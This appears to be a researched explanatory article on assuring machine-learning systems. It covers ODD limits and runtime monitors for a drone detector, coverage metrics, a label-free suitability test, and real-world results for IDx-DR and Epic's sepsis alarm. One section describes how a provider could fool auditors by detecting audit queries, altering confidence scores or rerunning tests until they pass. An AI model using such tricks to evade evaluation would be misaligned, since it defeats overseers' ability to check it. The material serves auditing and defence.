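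Kaakai and colleagues also describe an AI component for takeoff with an upper speed limit of 0.4 times the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this at takeoff. Either the developer meant to exclude them, or a requirement is missing and the operator will discover this in service. Mistakes in units can also go unnoticed. If someone enters an altitude of 40 feet (12 meters) as 40 meters, it passes a check for 20 to 50 meters.

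For now, the objectives are guidance. EASA opened its first formal proposal on AI for a three-month consultation in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal is a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply that framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving toward such requirements in September 2026. Companies with an interest in the rules are helping to write them. The group that helped draft the first proposal includes Amazon, Boeing and Thales, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

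Industry is also writing a technical standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that builds partly on the work of Kaakai and colleagues. In August 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE released a draft for comment, and their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

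### Switching in time

*Runtime assurance* is a method for using a complex component that engineers can't prove safe in advance. A monitor watches the component and switches control to a recovery function, such as a simpler program or a pilot, when some value passes a preset threshold. ASTM International describes this arrangement in its standard F3269-21.

In ASTM's version, the monitor checks the component's outputs. Torens and colleagues extend the monitoring to the inputs. This makes sense for a person detector, because the output "nobody on the pad" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. When their monitors raise an alarm, the aircraft would recover by discarding the detector's output, disabling the automatic landing and handing over to a human pilot.

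ASTM leaves designers to choose the thresholds. Torens and colleagues recommend doing this with earlier work by Schierman and colleagues, who formally define three safety regions, Types I, II and III. These regions help a designer place one boundary for warning and another for switching. Both boundaries have to come before the real limit because people and machines take time to react.

Made-up numbers can illustrate this for the ODD's upper limit of 50 meters. Suppose the drone climbs at up to 2 m/s and the recovery function needs 1.5 seconds to stop the climb. The drone can rise 3 meters in that time, so the recovery function must take over by 47 meters. If a pilot needs 5 seconds' notice to step in before that, the warning must come by 37 meters. This creates three zones: normal operation up to 37 meters, a warning zone from 37 to 47, and a final zone above 47 in which the recovery function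 must already be in control.

With the same margins at the lower limit of 20 meters, a drone descending at 2 m/s would trigger the warning at 33 meters and the switch at 23. Only the 4 meters between 33 and 37 would be free of warnings. The designer could shrink the margins by making the monitor use the drone's actual speed and direction, or by limiting how fast the drone climbs and descends.

An aircraft near a boundary may also cross it repeatedly. If the detector comes back on each time the aircraft returns to the ODD, control can switch back and forth. If it stays off after the first crossing, a gust of wind could disable it for the rest of the flight. Torens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the component may be reactivated. They recommend reducing its functions gradually instead of cutting them off without warning.

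The lower limit is a more basic problem because every landing passes through the last 20 meters. A person who walks onto the pad at that stage is outside the detector's domain. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak propose using several detectors, each trained for its own range of altitudes. Their software works out every state the aircraft could reach in the next step and switches on enough detectors that at least one will be inside its ODD.

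In one example, an aircraft has two altimeters. One uses a laser and works from 0 to 30 meters, and the other uses satellite signals and works from 15 to 1,000 meters. Both work from 15 to 30 meters, so the software can switch between them in that range. If the aircraft could reach a state that no component covers, the designer has to rule out that state or add another component. The method guarantees a component that is inside its *stated* ODD, so if the stated ODD is too broad, the software will select a component that doesn't work.

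### Covering the whole domain

EASA therefore expects the test data to cover the whole ODD. In its guidance, it asks for both *completeness*, meaning the data include all the relevant combinations of conditions, and *representativeness*, meaning the data follow the distribution of conditions specified for the ODD.

The DLR flights were not designed to meet this standard. The team planned the six flights inside the limits at 20 or 40 meters, with one leg at 30 meters, all at 5 m/s. The ODD extends to 50 meters and 10 m/s, so the evidence for most of it comes from a few tested points.

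Filling in the rest is difficult because there are so many combinations. Suppose an assessor divides the altitude range into 6 steps, speed into 5, camera angle into 4, and each of the four picture measurements into 5. This gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 5⁴, or 75,000 combinations. The 587 labeled pictures could cover at most 0.8 percent of them, even if each picture fell into a different one. The assessor can remove combinations that can't occur, such as a completely black picture with many edges.

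In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) work through this for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the system's previous advice. They divide these inputs into steps, which gives 55,296,000 combinations.

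They first assume that the other aircraft flies level and leave out the previous advice, which reduces the number of combinations to 192,000. They then remove cases in which the altitude difference is too large for a near collision, which they define as a gap of less than 100 feet. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can cover about 530 feet in 10 seconds, so with 10 seconds left, a difference above about 630 feet can't lead to a near collision. They also remove cases in which the aircraft are already moving apart, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

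The 1.97 million rows of data from their existing simulations covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 percent. The simulations had another purpose, so the low coverage is unsurprising. The list of missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn it into new tests.

Stefani and colleagues describe the physical reductions as conservative, but the largest reduction came from assuming level flight, although real aircraft also climb and descend, and from omitting the previous advice. Removing diverging aircraft is also debatable, since bad advice could turn one of them back toward the other. A combination counts as covered once a single data point falls into it, whether or not the system gave the right advice there.

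Completeness also doesn't measure whether the data has the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), by the same group, measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)], where P is the target distribution and Q is the distribution of the data. The divergence is zero if the two match. If half of all encounters should be within 500 feet of altitude but 90 percent of the data are, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The group treats a divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure.

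Their data on altitude differences covered about 90 percent of the steps in the range, but most of the differences were bunched within 500 feet, and the divergence from the target distribution was 1.04. On a second measure, Cramér's V, the same data scored "good". EASA sets no thresholds for either measure, and the group based the target distribution for this demonstration on expert judgment. A developer could therefore pass by choosing a convenient measure or target, unless an assessor fixes both in advance.

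### Letting the data draw the boundary

A developer can define an ODD from recorded data instead of stating it first and then looking for data to fill it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) scores a new condition by how close it is to the recorded ones. Each recorded point contributes exp(−D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance to that point, computed with a separate matrix for each point. This contribution is 1 at the point itself and falls toward 0 with distance.

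To combine the contributions, the method subtracts each one from one, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from one. If a condition is at a distance of 1 from one recorded point and 2 from another, the contributions are 0.61 and 0.14, and the combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the developer sets using recordings held back for this purpose. Because the score falls gradually, it can also trigger a warning before the system reaches the boundary.

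Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs they already knew. They set the threshold to exclude about 10 percent of valid recordings. Over 99 percent of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59 percent of the points inside the ODD for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it. This caution is appropriate for a validated domain, but an operator would lose much of the system's intended use until someone collected more data.

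An outside assessor who has the recordings can also reproduce the boundary, because the software is public and the method gives the same result every time for the same data and settings. However, the system may be unsafe inside the boundary, which only shows where data exist. A dangerous condition in the recordings stays inside the ODD unless someone recognizes it and labels it as excluded.

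## The suitability filter, a test for lost accuracy without labelled data

Suppose a company buys an image classifier that was 85 percent accurate in its developer's test. The company has thousands of its own pictures but no correct answers for them, and it wants to know whether the classifier will be about as accurate on these.

Checking whether new images resemble the old ones does not show whether a model has become less accurate. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined a tumor-detection model on tissue images from two outside sites. Both sets of images differed greatly from those at the original site, but the model became much less accurate on only one set. An alarm for unfamiliar data can also miss changes that make a model worse. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), such an alarm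 went off in 43 percent of the time windows after a harmless change in the radio signals, but in only 13 percent after a change that made the model much worse.

Paying experts to label some of the company's pictures would be expensive, and some correct answers, such as whether a released prisoner commits another crime, arrive very late. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for lost accuracy that does not need the correct answers.

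### From the model's outputs to a verdict

The developer needs two sets of labeled data that were not used to train the classifier. One is the ordinary test set, and the other is a hold-out set for building the filter.

For each input, a classifier computes a raw score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The filter uses these numbers to calculate 12 signals without needing the correct answer. The signals include the highest probability, the gap between the two highest raw scores, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

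A formula then turns the signals into an estimated chance that the prediction is right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of the signals plus a constant. The developer picks the weights that best fit the hold-out set, where the labels show which predictions were right. On satellite pictures, the resulting estimates distinguished right predictions from wrong ones only 77.5 percent of the time, but the filter uses only their average, which is close to the classifier's accuracy on a large dataset if the estimates are well calibrated. The filter calculates one average for the test set and another for the customer's data.

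Someone also has to set a margin, m, which is the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The statistical test starts from the assumption that the drop is larger than m, and works out how likely such good results would be if that were true. Medical researchers use the same kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test statistic is

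t = (user average + m − test average) / √(s²_test/n_test + s²_user/n_user)

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates and n is the number of cases. If results this good would occur at most 5 percent of the time, the filter returns SUITABLE. With large samples, this means a t of at least about 1.65. Otherwise it returns INCONCLUSIVE.

The filter has no "unsuitable" verdict because t can be low either when accuracy has dropped too far or when the sample is too small to show that it hasn't. In an invented example, the test set has 2,000 cases with an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the customer's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.22, and the margin is 0.05.

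| Customer's cases | Customer's average | t | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.83 | 2.78 | SUITABLE |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | INCONCLUSIVE |
| 500 | 0.79 | −0.93 | INCONCLUSIVE |

With 50 cases, the customer should collect more data and repeat the test. With 500 cases and an average of 0.79, the estimated drop of 6 points exceeds the margin, and more data will probably not help. The verdict is the same both times, so the customer should also ask for the averages and sample sizes.

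### Results on pictures and comments

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on classifiers that identify the type of building or land use in satellite pictures (62 types), the genetic treatment that cells in microscope pictures received (1,139 treatments), and whether online comments are toxic. They divided the data into batches, for example by year and region, and treated each batch as a customer's data. They set the margin to zero, so a batch was suitable only if the classifier was at least as accurate on it as on the test set.

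In this table, a verdict is correct if the filter approved a suitable batch or returned INCONCLUSIVE for an unsuitable one. The last column gives the share of unsuitable batches the filter approved.

| Customer's data | Correct verdicts | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, same period as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cells, same experiments as training | 100% | 0% |
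| Cells, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Comments, grouped by the identity they mention | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The average false approval rates are all below the intended 5 percent, but for cells from new experiments the results varied so much among the three trained models that the true rate could be higher. The cell pictures were also an easy test, because the classifier's accuracy on them ranged from about 2 to 50 percent depending on the batch, and large differences are easier to detect.

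For the satellite pictures, the researchers also sorted nearly 29,000 runs by how much accuracy had changed:

- When accuracy fell by more than 3 points, which happened in about 8,400 runs, the filter never approved the batch.
- When it fell by less than 3 points, there were a few false approvals.
- When it rose by less than 3 points, the filter often failed to approve a suitable batch.
- When it rose by more than 3 points, the filter approved at least 80 percent of the batches, and above 6 points it approved all of them.

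These runs reuse three trained models and 46 batches of pictures, some of which overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials.

The zero margin also makes the results look better than a customer should expect. Pouget and colleagues found that the filter often overestimated accuracy on the customer's pictures, and that the overestimate tended to grow as accuracy fell, though by less than the fall itself. Suppose accuracy falls by 8 points and the filter overestimates it by 4, so the drop looks like 4 points. The filter still withholds approval with a margin of zero, but with a margin of 5 points and enough pictures, it wrongly approves the batch. When the researchers tried a 5-point margin on later satellite pictures, the overestimates raised the rate of false approvals.

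The filter's error rate also depends on which signals it uses. On the later satellite pictures, it made fewer false approvals with only energy, a signal that combines all the raw scores, than with all 12 signals together (0.8 percent against 1.8). With only the spread of the raw scores, it approved 81 percent of the unsuitable batches.

### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the question

The overestimates come from a more basic problem that no choice of signals can remove. For example, a crude spam filter might mark a message as spam if it contains a link. In the developer's test, half of 1,000 messages are spam. Links appear in 90 percent of the spam and 30 percent of the ordinary mail, so the filter classifies 450 + 350 = 800 messages correctly. It is right for 75 percent of the messages with links and 87.5 percent of those without.

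A customer now has 1,000 unlabeled messages, of which 360 contain a link. At least two explanations fit:

| | Spam among the 360 with a link | Spam among the 640 without | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: a link is as strong a sign of spam as before | 270 | 80 | 830 |
| Case 2: spam is rarer, but spam and ordinary mail each contain links as often as before | 90 | 10 | 720 |

Case 1 is a covariate shift, and case 2 is a *label shift*, in which the share of each class changes but each class looks the same as before. Accuracy rises to 83 percent in case 1 and falls to 72 percent in case 2, although the unlabeled messages and the model's outputs are identical in both cases.

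The suitability filter would estimate 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83 percent, in both cases. With a 5-point margin, it would approve the spam filter both times, wrongly in case 2. Pouget and colleagues state that their method covers only covariate shift.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, even perfect knowledge of the old labeled data and the new unlabeled data is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. That also requires assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible answer to how likely each label is for each input. Their own method sets a confidence threshold on the old data and estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above it. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but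 they acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts.

The same limit applies to methods that compare several models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates many slightly different versions of a classifier and raises an alarm if these versions disagree with the original unusually often. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. In the spam example, the versions would disagree with the original equally often in both cases, because they would receive the same messages.

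When the cause of a shift is known, testers can reproduce the change on old data with known labels and measure its effect on the model, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. To do this, they have to separate real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data.

### When a detector can learn the boundary

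A more modest goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Such detection also has limits, because the developer of the detector has examples only of familiar data. Theorists call the task *learnable* if some method, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best possible error rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

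Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detecting unfamiliar data is not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is allowed. One reason is that the same picture could come from either source. Whether to accept it then depends on how common unfamiliar data will be in use, and the training data contain no information about that.

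Even when the two kinds of data are completely separate, Fang and colleagues show that a standard type of neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are so many possible ones that the guarantee has little practical value. The results are more encouraging when the unfamiliar pictures clearly differ in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

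Detecting unfamiliar inputs is much easier when there is a clear gap between them and familiar ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) assume that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Chemists use a similar nearest-neighbor check, but without this guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a gap if the two kinds of data do not overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly.

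The amount of training data this takes can depend on the distribution, which the developer doesn't know. If the familiar data fit inside a region of limited size, one sample size works for every such distribution. But nobody can confirm from familiar data alone that there is a gap, so a developer who relies on one is assuming something about data that no one has collected.

### What a few labels buy

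Labeling a small sample of the customer's own data removes much of this uncertainty. In the spam example, 250 randomly chosen messages would almost always be enough to distinguish 72 percent accuracy from 83 percent.

Pouget and colleagues propose using such a sample to correct the margin. The new margin is the old one, plus the filter's overestimate on the test set, minus its overestimate on the customer's data. In the first invented example, the filter estimated 83 percent accuracy for the approved batch. If experts label 250 of the 500 cases and find that the classifier got only 78 percent right, and the estimate for the test set was exact, the corrected margin is 0.05 + 0 − 0.05, or zero. This changes t from 2.78 to −1.85 and the verdict to INCONCLUSIVE, which is correct because the real drop is 7 points.

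At five minutes a case, those 250 labels would take an expert about 21 hours. The measured overestimate could still be off by about 4 points because of chance, and with only 50 labels it could be off by about 10, which is twice the original margin. The corrected test does not allow for this error. A customer with 250 labels can already estimate the accuracy directly, to within about 5 points, so the correction is mainly useful for later batches, and only while the shift stays the same.

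Another approach is to keep labeling a few cases as they arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper model to estimate the missing labels and uses the true labels to correct the helper's bias. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 12 percent of the unlabeled cases, judged by the helper's labels. On the labeled cases, its error rate is 13 percent by the helper's labels but 18 percent by the true ones. The corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 13), or 17 percent. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance.

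In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs and gave the monitor one labeled and 15 unlabeled pictures at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600, and the monitor raised the alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labeled pictures raised it at about step 800, and one that used no labels never did. Most of the benefit therefore came from the labels, and adding the unlabeled pictures reduced the number of labels needed by only about 40.

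The guarantee requires no assumptions about the helper or the kind of shift, but it limits false alarms, whose probability the researchers capped at 25 percent. The suitability filter is designed to limit false approvals, which matter more to someone worried about safety.

Labels also help with related problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated using a language model to estimate how common a category is. In the hardest setting, the estimate without labels was 30 percentage points too high, and labelling a tenth of the items almost eliminated the bias.

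### Who can run the test, and how to cheat

A developer running the suitability filter already has the classifier and the labeled data, and needs only a representative sample from the customer. If the customer's data are confidential, the customer can run the filter instead. The customer then needs the classifier's raw scores for every class, the filter's weights, and three numbers for the test set: the average estimate, its standard deviation and the number of cases. The customer cannot run the filter with an online service that returns only the winning class.

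An auditor also needs the labeled test and hold-out data to check that the weights and the test average are genuine. The auditor should draw the sample from the customer's records, because either company might select easy cases. Pouget and colleagues assume that both sides act in good faith and acknowledge that someone could deliberately get around the filter.

A dishonest developer could get unsuitable data approved in several ways. The filter only compares the customer's data with the test set, so choosing a harder test set lowers the standard. The developer could also try different signals and margins until one combination passes, or rerun the test on new samples. If a batch is just bad enough to be unsuitable, each run has a 5 percent chance of approving it, and 20 independent runs have a 64 percent chance of approving it at least once. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the settings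 and the number of runs in advance.

Changing the scores themselves is harder to notice. A developer could double all the raw scores whenever an input looks unfamiliar, which leaves the winning class the same but usually raises the model's confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the opposite trick, in which a lender lowers a model's confidence for certain applicants to turn them away as "uncertain" while the model's predictions stay accurate. The paper proposes that an auditor compare confidence with results on labeled reference data. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, would let the lender show that the scores come from the model it committed to, without revealing the model. The auditor again needs labeled data, which must include the kind of case the lender tampered with.

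A developer who can recognize the auditor's queries can answer them differently from other queries. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, and deleted the advertisements those searches would find. They also calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide a difference of one percentage point in how often the groups get a favorable decision.

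The auditor can submit some cases beforehand as an ordinary user and check whether the answers change in the audit. But if only 20 of the 400 queries are such cases and the developer alters only two answers, the auditor has less than a 10 percent chance of catching it. Godinot and colleagues therefore have the developer answer a much larger set of cases, and use cryptography to hide which ones the auditor will count. To be fairly sure of passing, a cheating developer would have to falsify many more answers, which makes it more likely that the auditor already has the original answer to at least one of those cases.

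## An eye-screening system and a sepsis alarm in clinical use

An auditor who needs labeled data can sometimes get them from a clinical trial. An independent laboratory supplied the correct diagnoses for the trial of IDx-DR, a system that screens people for diabetic eye disease, before the product went on sale. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021, researchers at one of those hospitals published a test in which the alarm performed much worse than Epic had reported.

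### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of patients get eye exams on the recommended schedule. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, allows patients to have the exam at their family doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. Without needing a doctor to read them, the software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. Patients with detected disease go to an eye specialist, and those with none detected return later for another test.

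The software contains a runtime monitor. One algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, color and exposure are good enough. If a photograph fails, the algorithm reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so that the operator can try again. A second algorithm runs only when all four photographs pass. It looks for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result.

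In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize IDx-DR. Between January and July 2017, they enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary-care practices. Ordinary staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after a four-hour course. If the software rejected their photographs three times, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

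To establish the correct answers, certified photographers used a different camera to take stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina than the software's images did, and made a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but a separate company locked the software beforehand and prevented IDx from accessing it or the results until the data were final.

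| Measure | Patients | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: diseased patients the software flagged | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity: other patients it cleared | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Imageability: patients who got a result | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The first two estimates differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. The specificity estimate also corrects for the deliberate recruitment of extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar.

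The trial's targets were 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity, and both estimates exceeded them. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85 percent. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent, so the trial established only that sensitivity was at least 75 percent, at its chosen confidence level.

The software never accepted the photographs of 33 patients. Ten of them (30 percent) had the disease, compared with 24 percent of the patients who got a result. The whole procedure catches 183 of the 208 patients with the disease (88 percent) if the clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, but only 173 (83 percent) if it sends them home. Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

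An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent in the laboratory, compared with 87 percent in the trial. One likely reason for the difference is that the laboratory's experts graded the same photographs as the software, so they could not see disease beyond the edge of the picture, as the trial's reading center could. The trial result still compares well with those of eye specialists who examined patients directly. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, they detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same grading standard.

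### The label as a boundary

The FDA authorizes a device for a stated use, and the label records it. In the current US label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the company limits LumineticsCore to:

- adults aged 22 or older with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy;
- photographs from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400;
- patients who are not pregnant, have no visual symptoms such as blurred vision, and have never had retinal surgery, retinal laser treatment or injections into the eye.

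Most of the stated boundary closely matches the domain validated in the trial. The youngest participant was 22, the camera was the same, and the trial excluded people with symptoms or earlier treatment. By contrast, the test flights of the drone at Cochstedt covered only a few points inside its limits.

The software checks only part of this boundary. It can reject a blurred photograph, but the clinic's staff have to ask whether the patient is pregnant or has recently had blurred vision. When the software gives no result, the label requires an immediate retest or a referral to an eye specialist. The label also warns that a patient who still has no result after eye drops may have sight-threatening disease.

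The label also limits what the result means. The software checks only for retinopathy. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. Those results weren't errors by the trial's definition, but a patient could easily take them to mean that their eyes were healthy.

A change of camera requires new evidence. The company's newer system, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye, with less contrast and a smaller field of view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate trial of LumineticsGo at eight primary-care practices in 2023, even though the system's image-quality check is essentially the original one.

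### How many patients get a result

Later studies suggest that the 96 percent imageability resulted from a painstaking protocol. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Germany between 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4 percent got a result. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1 percent, and the examiners could not get a full set from the other 10.5 percent.

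The two figures are not directly comparable. The German team allowed no retakes after a rejection and used no eye drops, because it wanted to imitate a busy office and avoid the small risk that the drops carry. It also accepted everyone with diabetes who agreed to take part. The patients were 8 to 92 years old, some had already had laser treatment, and some were photographed with a Zeiss camera. Many were therefore outside the US label. But in the American trial, only 64.7 percent of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, almost the same as the German figure, so much of the difference may come from retakes and eye drops.

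The failures were also concentrated among certain patients. Only 32 percent of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimeters got a result. Of 16 patients with documented swelling at the center of the left retina, which can threaten sight, half lacked a full set of photographs. Practice also reduced failures. The software rejected 46.9 percent of one medical student's cases on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8 percent after a break of more than six months. So the system depends on the operator's skill as well as the camera.

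When the software did give a result, it tended to grade cautiously. Hunfeld and colleagues compared its four grades of severity with an eye specialist's examination. The software's grade was higher in 41 percent of cases and lower in 4.8 percent. The specialist may have missed disease in some of the cases the software graded higher, since direct examination did poorly in the earlier studies. But when specialists graded the same photographs, the software's grade was still higher in 43.6 percent of cases, so it probably does overgrade.

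*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) supports the same conclusion. In that comparison, IDx-DR flagged 141 of 142 patients who needed a referral, but by the paper's counts it also flagged 191 of the 616 who did not. A needless visit to a specialist does much less harm than undetected disease, but a 31 percent false alarm rate would lead to many unnecessary appointments. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that using the system for screening without strict monitoring "remains complicated at present".

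### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model calculates a patient's risk from the hospital's electronic records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the first version, a fairly simple formula with fixed weights, using data from 405,000 patient encounters.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. The sample included 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of hospitalizations, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model's ranking score was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers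 called this "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure.

At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model alerted staff about 18 percent of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

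Only about one alert in eight was right, and nurses who learn this may begin to ignore all alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more septic patients than the two-thirds it already missed. The ranking score would have stayed the same, because it covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since the researchers had tested an untuned model.

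Epic also argued that the model should find patients whom doctors overlook, and that by the paper's numbers it would have found 183 of them. That is about 7 percent of the septic patients, or one for every 38 patients who set off an alert. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check an alert and how much earlier the 183 would be treated.

The alarm also performed poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's ranking scores in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

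### Failing on ordinary-looking data

A sepsis model uses ages, pulse rates, laboratory values and doctors' orders. At a new hospital, each of these can be well within the range of the training data while the model predicts poorly, because their relation to the correct answer has changed. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would miss this change. The suitability filter would not help either, because it depends on that relation staying the same.

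One cause is the mix of patients. Some people arrive at the emergency department with sepsis, and others develop it days into a hospital stay for something else. Sepsis is harder to predict in the second group because their other serious problems affect the same measurements. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which researchers concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. However, those hospitals may also have less sepsis to detect.

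The timing of treatment also matters, because Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as an input. For example, two hospitals might each have 40 septic patients. Doctors at the first give antibiotics only when they are fairly sure, to 100 patients, including all 40 with sepsis. Doctors at the second give them at the first suspicion, to 400 patients, again including all 40. A model trained at the first hospital would learn that a patient on antibiotics has a 40 percent risk of sepsis, but at the second the risk is 10 percent. No single patient's record would look odd, though someone counting total antibiotic orders might notice a difference.

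An antibiotic order also shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. An alarm triggered by the order may score well in a test without giving the doctor new information.

Finally, a developer and a hospital can define the correct answer differently. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which depend on how each hospital's staff code a stay. Billing codes also don't record the hour sepsis began, so they are poor evidence of whether a warning came early enough. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the project said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides disagreed about the onset and timing of sepsis. He considered a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and of little clinical use. The developer's and the hospital's figures can therefore both be correct, and a buyer who compares them without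 reading the definitions will be misled.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible machine-learning method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it was trained using a clinical definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and a marked decline in organ function.

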